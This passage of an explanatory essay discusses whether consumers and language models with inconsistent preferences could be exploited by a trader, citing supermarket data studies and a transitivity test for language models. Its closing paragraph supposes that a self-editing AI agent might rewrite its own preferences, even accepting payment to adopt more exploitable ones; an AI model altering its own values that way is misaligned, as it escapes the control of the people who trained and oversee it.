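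However, a small index is weak evidence that a shopper has orderly preferences. The researchers also simulated households that divided the same budgets among the goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated the test, far fewer than among the real households. A household with no settled preferences could therefore look almost impossible to exploit on this measure.

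An exploiter would also look for the worst inconsistencies, not the average ones. A few households had a typical index above 10%, and older, poorer and less educated households tended to have higher values. Finding the most profitable circle is hard because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ circles. Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four steps. In a comment on the article, Smeulders and colleagues (2013) proposed maximum and minimum versions of the index that a computer can calculate efficiently. The maximum is more relevant to an agent worried about a capable exploiter.

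No such exploiter appears in the data. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character", and he would face practical problems. In the example, he needs seven packets of coffee in March but buys only the six in April's basket at March prices, so he would have to borrow one and return it in April. The estimates therefore measure what a well-informed trader could take under favourable conditions, not what anyone took. The absence of such traders from four supermarkets also doesn't show how an agent would fare against somebody who studied its preferences and designed offers for it.

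A trader who knows a shopper's plans can profit even if the shopper's preferences are consistent. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes a trader who knows what a consumer will buy in each period and buys the same baskets in a cheaper order. Suppose a man buys one loaf for $1 when he is poor and, after a pay rise, three loaves at $2 each. The trader could buy three loaves at the low price and one at the high price, paying $5 in total, and sell them to the man for $7. The man bought more bread when he could afford it, so editing his values would not be a sensible way to save the $2.

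Changing tastes could also produce inconsistent purchases. Echenique and colleagues looked for this in purchases of ice cream, which people buy more of in summer. If the seasons changed what people wanted, comparing summer with winter should produce larger violations than comparing two seasons outside the summer peak. But the average index was 1.52% between summer and winter and 2.16% between winter and spring. This is some evidence that the households' tastes were stable, though stores may hide a seasonal change in taste by lowering prices when demand is high. It does not measure how much an agent would lose if it could change its tastes overnight.

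### Tests on language models

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a test of transitivity for large language models that uses three comparisons. A model that chooses A over B and B over C passes if it also chooses A over C. If the first two choices do not form a chain, for example because the model prefers both A and C to B, the test does not score the set, since either answer to the third comparison would be consistent.

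A model that compared flats by the tenant's majority rule would fail this test on the three flats in the earlier example, and one that answered at random would fail half of the sets the test scored. A failure rate is therefore easier to interpret if we also know whether the model gives the same answers when asked again and whether its circular preferences run in the same direction, as those of May's students did.

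Such a test does not show whether a trader could take anything from the model. A model with circular choices might refuse to pay for exchanges, or remember what it started with and decline to buy it back. A model that ranked every set of three consistently might still lose money if its choices changed with the wording of an offer, as people's prices and choices do. To measure the loss, somebody would have to give the model something to keep, make it a series of offers and count what it had left.

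Even then, the result would apply to a model that got its preferences from training and could not freely rewrite them. A self-editing agent might remove a circle in its preferences after the first offer, as Chu and Chu's participants corrected their prices after a few losses. It might also accept a payment to adopt preferences that were easier to exploit, which no participant in these experiments could do.
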